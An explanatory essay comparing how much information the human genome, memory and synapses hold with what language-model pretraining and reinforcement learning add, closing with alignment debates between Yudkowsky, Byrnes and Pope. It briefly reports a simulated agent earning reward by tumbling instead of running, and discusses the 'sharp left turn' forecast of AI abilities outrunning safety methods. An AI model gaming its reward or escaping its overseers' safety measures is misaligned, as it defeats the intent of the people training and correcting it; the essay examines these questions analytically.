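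### A lifetime of experience

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, 2024) estimates that the human senses take in about a billion bits per second, while behavior conveys only about 10. A fast typist, for example, hits about ten keys a second, and English text carries about one bit per letter. Seventy years with 16 waking hours a day contain about 1.5 billion seconds, so a lifetime comes to around 10¹⁸ bits of sensory input and 15 billion bits conveyed by behavior.

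Both totals count the information transmitted, and neither measures how much the brain keeps. The lower total isn't a strict limit on learning, because the senses could shape the brain without that information passing through a deliberate action.

In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated that people retain around a billion bits in total, or 0.7 bits per waking second over 70 years. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) describes his methods, which all pointed to about this total. In one, he imagined that people store each picture they look at as a random code, and calculated that the codes would need 10 to 14 bits each to explain how well people recognise the pictures later. In another, he used a dictionary to estimate how many words students knew and counted 30 to 50 bits per word. Another researcher published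 a detailed critique, to which Landauer replied.

Mollica and Piantadosi estimated how much information an average adult has learned about English. At each level of language, they estimated a learner's uncertainty before learning and subtracted the uncertainty left afterwards.

| What the learner acquires | Lower estimate (bits) | Best guess (bits) | Upper estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 375 | 750 | 1,500 |
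| Sound sequences of 40,000 words | 200,000 | 400,000 | 640,000 |
| Meanings of those words | 554,000 | 12,000,000 | 40,000,000 |
| How common each word is | 40,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Grammar | 134 | 697 | 1,394 |
| Total | 794,000 | 12.5 million | 40.8 million |

Mollica and Piantadosi's best guess is that a person learns about 1.5 megabytes of information about their language, or nearly 2,000 bits a day for 18 years. Almost all of it is word meanings, which they model as regions in a space with a few hundred dimensions. Learning a word narrows its possible meaning from the whole space to a small region. From distances between nouns in a database of word meanings, they estimate that this narrowing provides 0.5 to 2 bits per dimension. One bit in each of 300 dimensions gives 300 bits per word.

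The paper's formula appears to give half the correct number of bits. The paper defines R and r as standard deviations, and narrowing a Gaussian from R to r in N dimensions removes N log₂(R/r) bits, twice what the formula gives. With the full amount, the best guess for all of English would rise to about 24 million bits, or 3 megabytes. That is still below the paper's original upper estimate, which would also double.

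These counts assume a learner with few innate biases. If the genome makes some meanings or sound patterns more likely than others, a child needs fewer bits from experience to learn the right ones, and some of the 12.5 million bits belong in the genome's budget. The counts also leave out any change in the brain that tests can't detect.

### Synapses

Experience changes the strength of a synapse. The number of strengths the brain can reliably tell apart sets how many bits one synapse can store.

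In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) used electron microscopy to reconstruct a tiny block of a rat's hippocampus, a brain region that helps form memories. Larger synapses transmit more strongly, so they used size as a stand-in for strength. They looked for pairs of synapses between the output fibre of one neuron and a single branch of another. Both synapses in such a pair have the same history of signals from the two neurons, so any difference in their sizes shows how imprecisely the brain sets synapse size.

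Bartol and colleagues had 17 pairs of synapses, including 7 from two other animals. Sizes within a pair were nearly the same, with a typical variation of 8.3%, while sizes across the whole sample varied by a factor of 60. They calculated that about 26 distinguishable sizes fit into that range, or 4.7 bits per synapse. A stricter standard gave 23 sizes and 4.5 bits. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) cites this work and a 2024 study for a range of 4 to 5 bits.

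Neighbouring sizes overlap in this count, so a reader would sometimes mistake one for the next. Treating the variation as Gaussian noise, a reader could recover about

log₂(ln 60 / (0.083 × √(2πe))) ≈ 3.6 bits

from a synapse, if synapses used the whole range of sizes evenly on a logarithmic scale. Real synapses don't, since most are small. In the other direction, some of the variation within pairs may come from causes other than imprecise learning, and for that reason Bartol and colleagues present 26 as a minimum.

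A synapse can't take in 4.7 new bits from a single event. An arriving signal triggers the release of chemical messenger only some of the time, so the synapse has to average over many signals to set its strength accurately. If release happens one time in ten, Bartol and colleagues calculate that this takes 1,306 signals, or about 22 minutes at one signal per second.

The number of synapses is less certain than the number of bits per synapse. Published counts of neurons and synapses vary widely, according to Nowinski's *On human nanoscale synaptome* (2024). A common round figure for the human brain is 100 trillion synapses, which at 3.6 to 4.7 bits each gives 360 to 470 trillion bits, or 45 to 59 terabytes. Mollica and Piantadosi cite an older estimate of 10 trillion bits, based on the number of synapses in the cortex.

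This figure is a capacity, and probably a generous estimate. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* notes that only an ideal observer with direct access to every synapse would recover all of the bits. A brain has to retrieve them through the firing of neurons, which may recover far fewer. The paper also counts the information stored in where a synapse grows. Choosing one of 1,000 possible partners would store about 10 bits, more than the synapse's strength does.

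New memories also overwrite old ones. In a model from *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, where each synapse has only two strengths, the information that a large number of synapses can hold grows with the square root of that number, so a hundred times as many synapses would store only ten times as much. The model works best when each new pattern changes only a small, random fraction of the synapses. A brain's synapses may also have random strengths that record nothing about the world, like the weights of an untrained network.

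| Budget | Estimate (bits) | Range (bits) | Kind of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained genome, whole body | about 500 million | 140 to 660 million | Rough ceiling on stored information |
| Lifetime memory (Landauer) | about 1 billion | Order of magnitude only | Stored information that tests can detect |
| Language alone (Mollica and Piantadosi) | 12.5 million | 0.8 to 41 million | Part of lifetime memory |
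| Synapses | about 400 trillion | 10 to 470 trillion | Capacity |

By these figures, a person's memory holds as much information as the constrained genome, to within a factor of a few. The synapses could hold several hundred thousand times as much as either, and there are around 100,000 synapses for every bit in Landauer's total. Some of the extra capacity may store skills and perception that memory tests miss, and some may make storage reliable, but there is no estimate of how much.

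### Why the genome can't list the wiring

*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) begins with the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and a genome of about 100 million base pairs, or 200 million bits. A table of which neurons connect to which has 302 × 302, or about 91,000, entries. At one bit each, the table would take up less than a two-thousandth of the genome, so the genome could in principle list every connection.

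The human cortex has about 10 billion neurons, and Shuvaev and colleagues estimate that listing its connections would take at least 10¹⁵ bits. That is about 170,000 times the raw size of the human genome and about 2 million times the size of its constrained part. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist and co-author of the study, named this mismatch the genomic bottleneck in a 2019 paper. The mismatch remains even if the list includes only connections that exist, because that list would still take about 260 terabytes.

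The genome therefore has to encode rules from which the wiring grows. A rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size. Neurons can also recognise partners by molecules on their surfaces, and the cortex repeats similar modules many times. A wiring plan built from such rules contains no more inherited information than the genome, however large the brain. Chance events in development add further bits, but those bits are not a product of natural selection.

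Simple rules of this kind explain repeated structures better than they explain specific knowledge, such as a spider's ability to build a web or a rat's fear of a fox's smell. Shuvaev and colleagues therefore tested whether a small set of rules can produce a network that performs a particular task.

### Growing a network from a small "genome"

The method uses a small neural network to generate the weights of a large one. Each neuron in the large network has a binary label, like a set of molecular tags. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. It does this for every pair of neurons, so its parameters serve as the genome.

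The two networks train in alternation. The large network trains on its task for a while, then the small network learns to approximate the large network's weights, and the weights it generates become the large network's starting point for the next round. After 500 rounds on image tasks, the researchers tested the large network on new images using the generated weights, with no further training.

| Task | Parameters in the large network | Parameters in the "genome" | Compression | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after full training |
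|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 636,010 | 1,973 | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| MNIST digits | 636,010 | 613 | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 images | 1,369,738 | 14,958 | 92 times | 76% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 images | 1,369,738 | 3,798 | 361 times | 56% | 89% |

Random guessing gets 10% on both tasks. When the researchers shuffled the generated MNIST weights, accuracy before training fell to 10%, so the network's initial ability depended on how the weights were arranged. The shuffled network still learned much faster than an ordinary one, which suggests that the overall distribution of the weights helps learning even when their arrangement is random.

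Similar compression worked for video games. A network of 3.3 million parameters that plays BeamRider kept nearly all its skill at 492-fold compression and still played very well at about 3,500-fold. A much smaller network that controls a simulated running cheetah started close to its final performance when compressed 4.9-fold. With uncompressed networks, the cheetah often earned its reward by tumbling or sliding on its back, but with compressed ones it ran normally.

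Shuvaev and colleagues also tested whether a compressed network helps with a different task. Weights generated for MNIST digits slightly slowed learning to classify clothing. Weights generated for CIFAR-10 helped a network learn to read house numbers, and worked as well as copying all the trained CIFAR-10 weights, although the genome had about a hundredth as many parameters. With only the first layer transferred, the network reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data using generated weights, compared with 4.8 using copied weights. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights, presumably because those layers were specific to the original images. When the researchers raised gravity by half in the cheetah simulation, the compressed network started badly but adapted much faster than the uncompressed one, which first had to unlearn its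 earlier strategies.

Shuvaev and colleagues calculate their compression factors from parameter counts, as a stand-in for bits. At 32 bits each, the 1,973 parameters of the MNIST genome take about 63,000 bits. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues compressed an MNIST network of similar accuracy to about 3,000 bits, so the genome is far from the shortest description of such a network. The compression factors are also far below the 170,000 or more that the human cortex would need. Shuvaev and colleagues argue that their method can scale, because the smallest possible genome grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. But a genome with a fixed number of bits can specify only a limited number of different wirings, so a very small one would work only if some simple wiring can perform the task.

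They also acknowledge that their procedure doesn't work the way evolution does. What the large network learns changes the genome for the next round, as if parents passed on acquired skills, and gradient descent replaces selection.

### Innate structure or a way of learning

The genomic bottleneck has two competing interpretations. In one, the genome can specify little more than the kinds of neurons, the broad layout of the brain and the rules by which synapses change, and experience supplies the rest. In the other, compact rules in the genome can still specify many particular abilities. Shuvaev and colleagues lean towards the second. They argue that animals born with some abilities are more likely to survive their early weeks. In their simple model of survival, it takes several dozen generations for individuals with high innate ability to replace those that have to learn everything. They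 note that the model doesn't explain why many mammals stay helpless for so long.

We can't tell from the number of bits whether the genome encodes something like the MNIST genome or a short learning rule, because either would easily fit. One percent of the constrained genome is about 5 million bits, or 80 times as many as the MNIST genome. The limit on the genome's capacity rules out only a genome that lists most of the connections.

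Simulations can at least show what each kind of inheritance does. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, generated weights gave a network a better start, but after that it improved no faster than a network trained from random weights to the same level. Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, found the opposite pattern. In their simulation, every network in a population starts from inherited weights, trains briefly by gradient descent, and is then scored for fitness. The best three pass on their original weights with a little random noise added, but nothing they learned. Selection therefore favors networks that learn well, whether or not they start with any skill.

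Over 4,000 generations of this process, the starting networks' error on a task of matching items to their attributes ("a canary can fly") stayed flat or rose. But the number of passes through the data needed to learn the task fell from 1,597 to 148. On a pole-balancing task, the evolved networks kept the pole up for about 5 steps out of 1,000, no better than untrained ones. They did, however, choose the same direction as successful networks more often than chance.

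eLife, which published the study with its reviews, describes the evidence as incomplete. One reviewer finds the inheritance implausible because each parent passes on a full set of weights, which the genomic bottleneck rules out. The same reviewer asks for a comparison with networks that train a little in each generation without selection, to measure how much selection contributes. Another calls the algorithm a rediscovery of earlier methods that optimise starting weights for fast learning. With 100 networks per generation and 100 passes each, evolution used about 40 million passes to save 1,449. The networks were also evolved and tested on the same task.

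Each result follows from what the simulation was optimized for. Shuvaev and colleagues trained their simulated genome to reproduce weights that already worked, and the resulting networks performed well at birth. Midler and Vazquez scored networks only after learning, and their networks learned faster. Real animals have to survive both before and after they learn, so selection should favor both innate ability and fast learning, but neither simulation shows in what proportion.

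In language, it can be hard to tell how much information comes from the genome and how much from experience. Mollica and Piantadosi point out that strict innate limits on what a child will consider may not supply much more information than the right biases over an unlimited range of possibilities. Their lower estimate for word meanings assumes that a child is born with all 40,000 concepts and only has to match them to words. There are 40,000 factorial possible matchings, so learning the right one still takes 554,000 bits, about 15 of them for the first word. Their best guess is 11.4 million bits higher, and those extra bits come from experience only if the concepts are not innate.

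## Evolution and training compared, count by count

The information in a person's mind comes partly from the genome and partly from experience, while a language model acquires nearly everything during training. A comparison between evolution and training can therefore mislead if it matches different stages or different kinds of count. The table lists the four counts separately, using Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion training tokens) as the language model and DeepSeek-R1-Zero (5.3 million scored attempts) as the reinforcement-learning run.

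| Count (bits) | Human genome | Pretrained language model | Reinforcement-learning run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage size | 6 billion | 1.12 trillion at 16 bits per weight | The base model's file, rewritten in place |
| Stored information | 140–660 million (rough ceiling) | 90–160 billion from loss curves; 55–252 billion from capacity tests | No estimate; at most 1.4–5.3 million |
| Selected information | No measurement; about 100 million since the Cambrian by Kimura's calculation | No estimate at this size | No estimate; at most 5.3 million |
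| Transmitted information | No estimate for the whole history; at most about 150 million since the split from chimpanzees | At most 4 trillion | At most 1.4–5.3 million |

The row for selected information has the most gaps. To measure it for a genome, biologists would need to know which genomes mutation and chance would have produced without selection. Kimura's figure rests on a hypothesis about how mutation rates evolve. The count of protected sites would also give the selected information if selection alone had determined every protected letter, but it probably did not. For language models, the only direct estimate is 39 bits per parameter, for a network with 31 million parameters. That is probably far too high, and scaling it up to 70 billion parameters would scale up the error too.

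The natural counterpart of neutral evolution for the reinforcement-learning run is the same run with scores decided by coin tosses. Coin tosses would produce the true scores, and so the same final weights, once in 2^(5.3 million) runs, so a model at least as good as the real one must appear at least that often. The figure of 1.4 million in the other rows assumes that each question has a single right answer.

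The comparison lacks a total for the bits that selection has transmitted to the genome, because that total depends on how much fitness varied in every ancestral population over billions of years.

### A hundred billion bits against a few hundred million

Chinchilla's weights hold on the order of 10¹¹ bits, and the constrained part of the human genome holds around 500 million, so the model has about 200 times as much. Using the extremes of both ranges, the ratio could be anywhere from 80 to 1,800.

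The weight file is also 187 times the size of the genome, so stored information fills about 8% of each. The match is a coincidence because the model's percentage depends on how precisely its developers store the weights. At 4 bits per weight, the same 88 billion bits would fill 31% of the file.

The two totals measure different kinds of success. A bit in Chinchilla's total lowers the loss on text that the model has not trained on. The genome's total includes two bits for every letter that selection protects, whether the letter matters to the brain or the kidneys. The ratio of the totals shows how much more information the larger one contains, but not whether pretraining solved a harder problem than evolution did.

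### Reward bits and generations

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training started from a pretrained model, and human evolution after the split from chimpanzees started from an ape that already had a working brain. Because both processes altered something that already worked, they are easier to compare than a genome and a pretrained model.

A biology blog post, *Evolution explains the differences between the human and chimpanzee genomes* (2025), gives the numbers needed to check how many generations have passed since the two lineages split. The aligned parts of the genomes are about 98.6% identical and have 44 million differences, or 22 million for each lineage. Each person has about 100 new mutations, and a population fixes neutral mutations at the same rate as each individual acquires them. That implies 220,000 generations, which is close to 250,000 generations of 25 years each.

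The number of bits that selection could have added in that time depends heavily on which speed limit applies.

| Limit | Bits per generation | Over 250,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Kimura's rate | 0.29 | 72,500 |
| Older limits for mammals | 1 | 250,000 |
| Population size times cost of selection | 600 | 150 million |
| MacKay's model with recombination, 100 million sites | About 5,000 on average | All 100 million sites within about 20,000 generations |

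At one bit per generation, selection could have added 250,000 bits, or 31 kilobytes. That is enough to specify 125,000 DNA letters, or 0.6% of the 22 million that changed. The scores in the reinforcement-learning run could have conveyed 21 times as many bits as selection, or 6 times as many if each question had one right answer.

The ratio reverses under the bound that Hledík and colleagues proved, which allows human evolution 150 million bits, 28 times the training run's 5.3 million. Both limits multiply a number of samples by the bits that each sample can convey. A human generation allows 20,000 draws of a parent at 0.03 bits each, or 600 bits. A training step allowed 512 scored attempts at 1 bit each, or 512 bits. The limit for human evolution is higher mainly because it had 250,000 generations, while the training run had 10,400 steps. Hledík and colleagues note that in artificial selection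 and genetic algorithms, the resource used is often the number of organisms grown or evaluations run, and their bound also grows in proportion to that number.

MacKay's model effectively removes the speed limit for a genome of this size, so the total depends on how many sites needed to change.

The human genome offers a rough ceiling on that. Selection now protects about 246 million of its letters. Mutation and drift alone would have changed about 0.7% of them since the split, or 1.8 million. Given the ancestor's genome, specifying which letters changed, and to what, takes about 18 million bits. Selection contributed that much only if it determined every change. The figure leaves out selection too weak for geneticists to detect, but it suggests that 150 million is far too high. The limits for the human lineage run from about 72,500 bits, at Kimura's rate, to 18 million. The limits for the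 training run, 1.4 to 5.3 million, fall inside that range, so it isn't clear which process wrote more bits.

The model may also have kept far less information than the scores allow. In the addition experiment, policy-gradient training stored only about 57 bits specific to its 2,000 training problems.

Evolution and training both gain very little information from a great deal of activity. According to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the first version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition. If training attempts were as long, each token yielded less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. Pretraining gained about 0.06 useful bits per token, roughly 750 times as much. In human evolution, 10,000 people over 250,000 generations make 2.5 billion lives, so even at the 150-million-bit limit, evolution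 gained only 0.06 bits per life.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes the resulting puzzle. Reinforcement learning works well on language models, although the usual information-theoretic arguments imply that it can add very few bits and can only bring out behaviors already present in the base model. Worden answers the same puzzle about humans in the same way, arguing that language must rely mostly on abilities other primates already had.

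### Optimization power

A few bits can have large effects, so the number of bits that a process writes does not show how strongly it optimized. Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power starts from the outcome. The analyst ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and chooses a reference distribution over them. Then

optimization power = −log₂(share of the reference distribution that ranks at least as high as the actual outcome).

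Selected information is what the formula gives for weight settings ranked by loss or genomes ranked by fitness. The formula also applies to the behavior of a network or an organism, where the result can differ greatly from the number of bits stored.

A Go program can exert a lot of optimization power while storing very little information. In a conversation about AI goals, Alexander and Yudkowsky imagine a program that searches the game tree by brute force on a limitless computer until it plays about as well as AlphaGo, DeepMind's program, which combines search with large trained networks. The imaginary program needs little more than the rules of the game, perhaps 10,000 bits of code. If random legal moves would beat a certain opponent once in 2¹⁰⁰ games, either program exerts 100 bits of optimization power by winning once and 100,000 bits by winning 1,000 games in a row. The search program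 then exerts ten times as many bits as its code contains, because it computes good moves instead of storing them.

A brain grown from a genome is a similar case. Listing the connections in a human cortex would take at least 10¹⁵ bits, and very few random wirings would work as well as a real one. If we measure optimization power over possible wirings, it could be far more bits than the genome holds. Selection only had to find growth rules that produce a working brain, and those rules fit in the genome.

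The network that memorised 1,000 coin-toss labels is the opposite case. It stores 1,000 bits, but about half of all untrained networks classify new images at least as well. Its optimization power is about 1 bit when networks are ranked by accuracy on new images, and 1,000 bits or more on average when they are ranked by accuracy on the training labels. A large language model trained to memorise as many random strings as its weights can hold would likewise store hundreds of billions of bits and have almost no optimization power as a predictor of ordinary text.

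Evolution and pretraining have no common ranking of outcomes. Selection ranks organisms by how many descendants they leave, and Peck and Waxman's measure of a genome is nearly the same as the genome's optimization power on that scale. Pretraining ranks networks by how well they predict text. A newborn would score close to zero at predicting text, and a language model can't be ranked by descendants. Comparing how much the two processes optimized therefore requires choosing a scale, and measuring human optimization on the fitness scale requires knowing the share of possible organisms at least as fit as a human, which nobody knows.

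### The price of keeping what selection wrote

Selection has to keep removing harmful mutations just to maintain the information already in a genome. At the strong-selection limit of Hledík and colleagues, each bit of selection per generation maintains 69 million bits of information. Maintaining 500 million bits would therefore take 7.2 bits of selection per generation, so only about one person in 150 could become a parent.

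Weak selection would require only about 0.0005 bits per generation for the same total, but it maintains little information at each site. The weakly selected genes in the simulated population each held 0.088 bits. At that density, all 3 billion letters of the human genome would hold about 260 million bits. A genome with 500 million bits would therefore need some stronger selection, and recombination would have to let each death remove many harmful mutations at once.

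A trained network needs no such maintenance once training ends. Copies of the file are exact, so the information stays the same for as long as someone keeps one. During training, though, the weights are more like a genome, because weight decay keeps shrinking them and gradients have to keep restoring the ones that matter. Some of the ternary networks in the capacity experiments lost most of their stored facts late in training.

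Maintenance affects any comparison of rates, because much of the information that selection puts into an adapted genome only replaces bits that mutation removed.

### The information bottleneck

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked Yudkowsky why an AI punished for stealing during training would not develop a real aversion to stealing, as most children do. Yudkowsky answered that evolution and training differ in "the size of the information bottleneck". He based this on the difference in size between a genome and a network.

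He starts from the genome's 750 megabytes and supposes that 90% of it is junk and that a tenth of the rest controls the brain's wiring. That leaves 7.5 megabytes, or 60 million bits, for a brain with 100 trillion synapses. This is less than the 170 million bits that a third of the constrained genome would hold, and more than Worden's 10 million. An adult brain contains far more information, which it acquires by learning.

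Any innate tendency has to fit within those 7.5 megabytes. It also has to arise from mutations that alter parts the organism already has and that each take hundreds or thousands of generations to spread. Yudkowsky thinks this favors short additions to existing machinery. For example, a person can predict other people by using their own brain to simulate them. On his account, empathy took a small further change, which made people feel some of what they imagined others feeling and so helped them win allies.

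Experience then develops what the genome has prepared. Yudkowsky compares a child's upbringing to cold weather that makes some animals grow thicker fur. Growing fur in response to cold takes more innate machinery than growing it regardless, and the same cold would not make another species grow fur. Gradient descent changes a much larger network directly and doesn't need the same shortcuts, so he expects no loss function to give an AI a human's morality.

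*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, extends the argument to how well AI systems think. It estimates that selection gave human ancestors "a handful of information-theoretic bits per generation" and claims that gradient descent learns much more from a thousand batches of tokens than selection does from a thousand generations. The earlier estimates support this claim. If a batch has a million tokens, a thousand batches give about 63 million useful bits at Chinchilla's average rate. A thousand generations give 1,000 bits under the older limits and at most 600,000 under the newer bound.

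Yudkowsky and Soares combine this with the limited depth of language models. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, has 126 layers, so it can carry out only about 500 operations in sequence before producing a token. Their "wild guess" is that the language models of 2024 were enormous collections of relatively shallow memorised patterns, along with some deeper structures. They add that the models of 2025 seemed less shallow, and that reasoning models get around the limit by reading their own output. They note that natural selection can sometimes find deeper tricks because it can change how genes build the whole organism, while gradient descent adjusts numbers within a fixed design.

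The argument depends on how much information is stored and how fast selection adds it, and the estimates support a large gap in both. Evolution is limited by the speed of selection and the burden of maintaining the result. Space in the genome can't be the limit, because about 90% of the sequence seems free to vary.

The argument that a wide channel leads to shallow thinking is weaker. A network with room to memorise more doesn't have to do so. In Song and Ye's experiments, networks large enough to memorise a table of modular division learned the rule instead. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent has some bias towards solutions with short descriptions, though they think natural selection's bias is much stronger. The 500-operation limit comes from the number of layers, and a deep network could hold the same 10¹¹ bits as a shallow one.

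The step from a wide channel to different values holds up better in a limited form. If selection favored empathy partly because it took few bits to encode, then a process that can encode other solutions just as easily is under less pressure to find it. But we can't infer from this what training will find. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* uses the same difference to argue that humans are poor evidence that training will produce systems that search internally for ways to reach a goal. The genome's small size favored compact algorithms such as search, and gradient descent currently has no such bottleneck. The essay makes an exception for tasks with few patterns to exploit, such as randomised mazes.

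The bottleneck argument applies less clearly to reinforcement learning, whose channel is also narrow. The scores in the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run could convey at most 5.3 million bits, less than a tenth of the 60 million that Yudkowsky allows for brain wiring. If a narrow channel favors compact, reusable changes, reinforcement learning should favor them too, and the success of training just 13 numbers fits this. However, those changes act on a pretrained model that already holds around 10¹¹ bits, which may include the memorised patterns that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

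### Whether evolution corresponds to training

The strongest objections concern which stage of evolution or learning should be compared with which stage of training. In the LessWrong post *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, CuriousApe11 (2023) asked why people compare the two processes at all. Natural selection shapes the brain's architecture, its starting state and the rules by which it learns. An engineer chooses gradient descent as the learning rule, so it corresponds more closely to the way a brain learns than to natural selection.

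Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, had developed this view in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human breadth of ability.) He compares the genome to the code for building and training an AI system, learning within a lifetime to training, an adult to the trained model, and evolution to the engineers who write the code.

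Byrnes also argues that engineers are unlikely to hand that design work back to an automated search. Automated search suits programs that take little computation to run and are too complicated for people to write, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms, by contrast, take a lot of computation to run but rest on fairly simple principles. His claim does not cover searches that only adjust a few settings of a design made by people.

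Under this mapping, the counterpart of the 60 million bits for brain wiring is the training code. A program of 100,000 lines with 40 characters each takes 32 million bits before compression, so the 200-fold gap disappears. Chinchilla's 88 billion bits should instead be compared with what a person learns in a lifetime, which Landauer estimated at about a billion bits. The model still has about 90 times as much, but it also trained on far more text. Someone who heard or read 30,000 words a day for 20 years would take in about 220 million words, and Chinchilla's training text was several thousand times as long.

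Byrnes's mapping shows that comparing a genome with a pretrained model mixes two stages. It doesn't show how much the genome specifies, since 60 million bits could encode a learning rule, many particular instincts or both. In a reply to CuriousApe11, Byrnes says he thinks evolution mostly designed a learning algorithm, while psychologists such as Steven Pinker give lifetime learning a smaller role. He places Yudkowsky and Soares closer to Pinker. Byrnes and Yudkowsky still agree that an AI would not inherit human drives. Byrnes's reason is that he expects engineers to write their own reward functions and largely ignore the ones evolution built.

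The mapping also fits pretraining imperfectly, because a language model starts from random weights and training has to supply both what the genome gives a child and what the child learns. Alexander made this point himself in the conversation, noting that evolution and childhood happen at different times through different algorithms, while for an AI both happen at once through the same one. Charlie Steiner, also answering CuriousApe11, adds that evolution may become the better analogy for future systems that learn how to learn.

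### How much faster than evolution a brain learns

Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, uses the gap between the two stages to argue against the forecast of a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly generalise far beyond its training while the methods for keeping it safe fail. Supporters of this forecast point to humans, whose abilities grew enormously in a short time by evolutionary standards.

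In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope attributes the jump in human capabilities to culture, which began to preserve some of what people learned when nearly all of it had previously been lost at death. If a brain updates itself twice a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution makes one. He calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 of this learning survives through culture, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

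Pope counts updates, but an update is not a fixed amount of information. Landauer's estimate is a billion bits per lifetime. If culture passes on one part in 10,000 of that, it transmits 100,000 bits per generation. This is 100,000 times the older limit of one bit for evolution, which matches Pope's figure, but only about 170 times the newer limit of 600 bits. Culture is far ahead under either limit, but the size of its lead depends on how much information evolution can add per generation, which is unsettled.

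Pope then argues that AI development has no comparable waste to eliminate. Developers put most of their computation into one large training run instead of millions of runs for much smaller models. He cites a method for learning good starting weights that used 10 to 40 times more computation on its inner learning process than on the outer one. Later researchers removed almost all of the inner computation and got about the same performance. He allows that AI could speed up suddenly in other ways, such as AI systems doing AI research.

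Pope concludes from this that evolution should play no part in forecasts of AI progress. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that the same standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases, because the mechanisms being compared rarely match exactly. Pope's numbers explain how human abilities could jump without a sudden change in the brain, which weakens the human precedent for a similar jump in AI. Evolution could still be evidence on other questions, such as whether a system ends up with the goal its training rewarded.

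In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope also answers Yudkowsky on values. According to a reader's summary, Yudkowsky thinks gradient descent will be harder to align than evolution because it is blunter and less simple. Pope replies that evolution acted only on the learning process, through the genome. A trainer can correct a model's outputs directly, while selection could not penalize a fondness for ice cream before ice cream existed. The relevant count for this reply is transmitted information. A training signal can affect any behavior that comes up in training, and pretraining transmits far more bits than selection did, although more bits help only if they carry the right signal.

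Reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning is the stage of training that most resembles evolution, since a model may generate thousands of tokens before it receives a single score. A commenter on Pope's post asked whether this should revive the analogy. Another replied that an important difference remains, because training can use the contents of the reasoning to update the weights, while what an organism perceives during its life never enters its offspring's genome. The model also keeps its weights from one attempt to the next, whereas every new brain starts learning from scratch.
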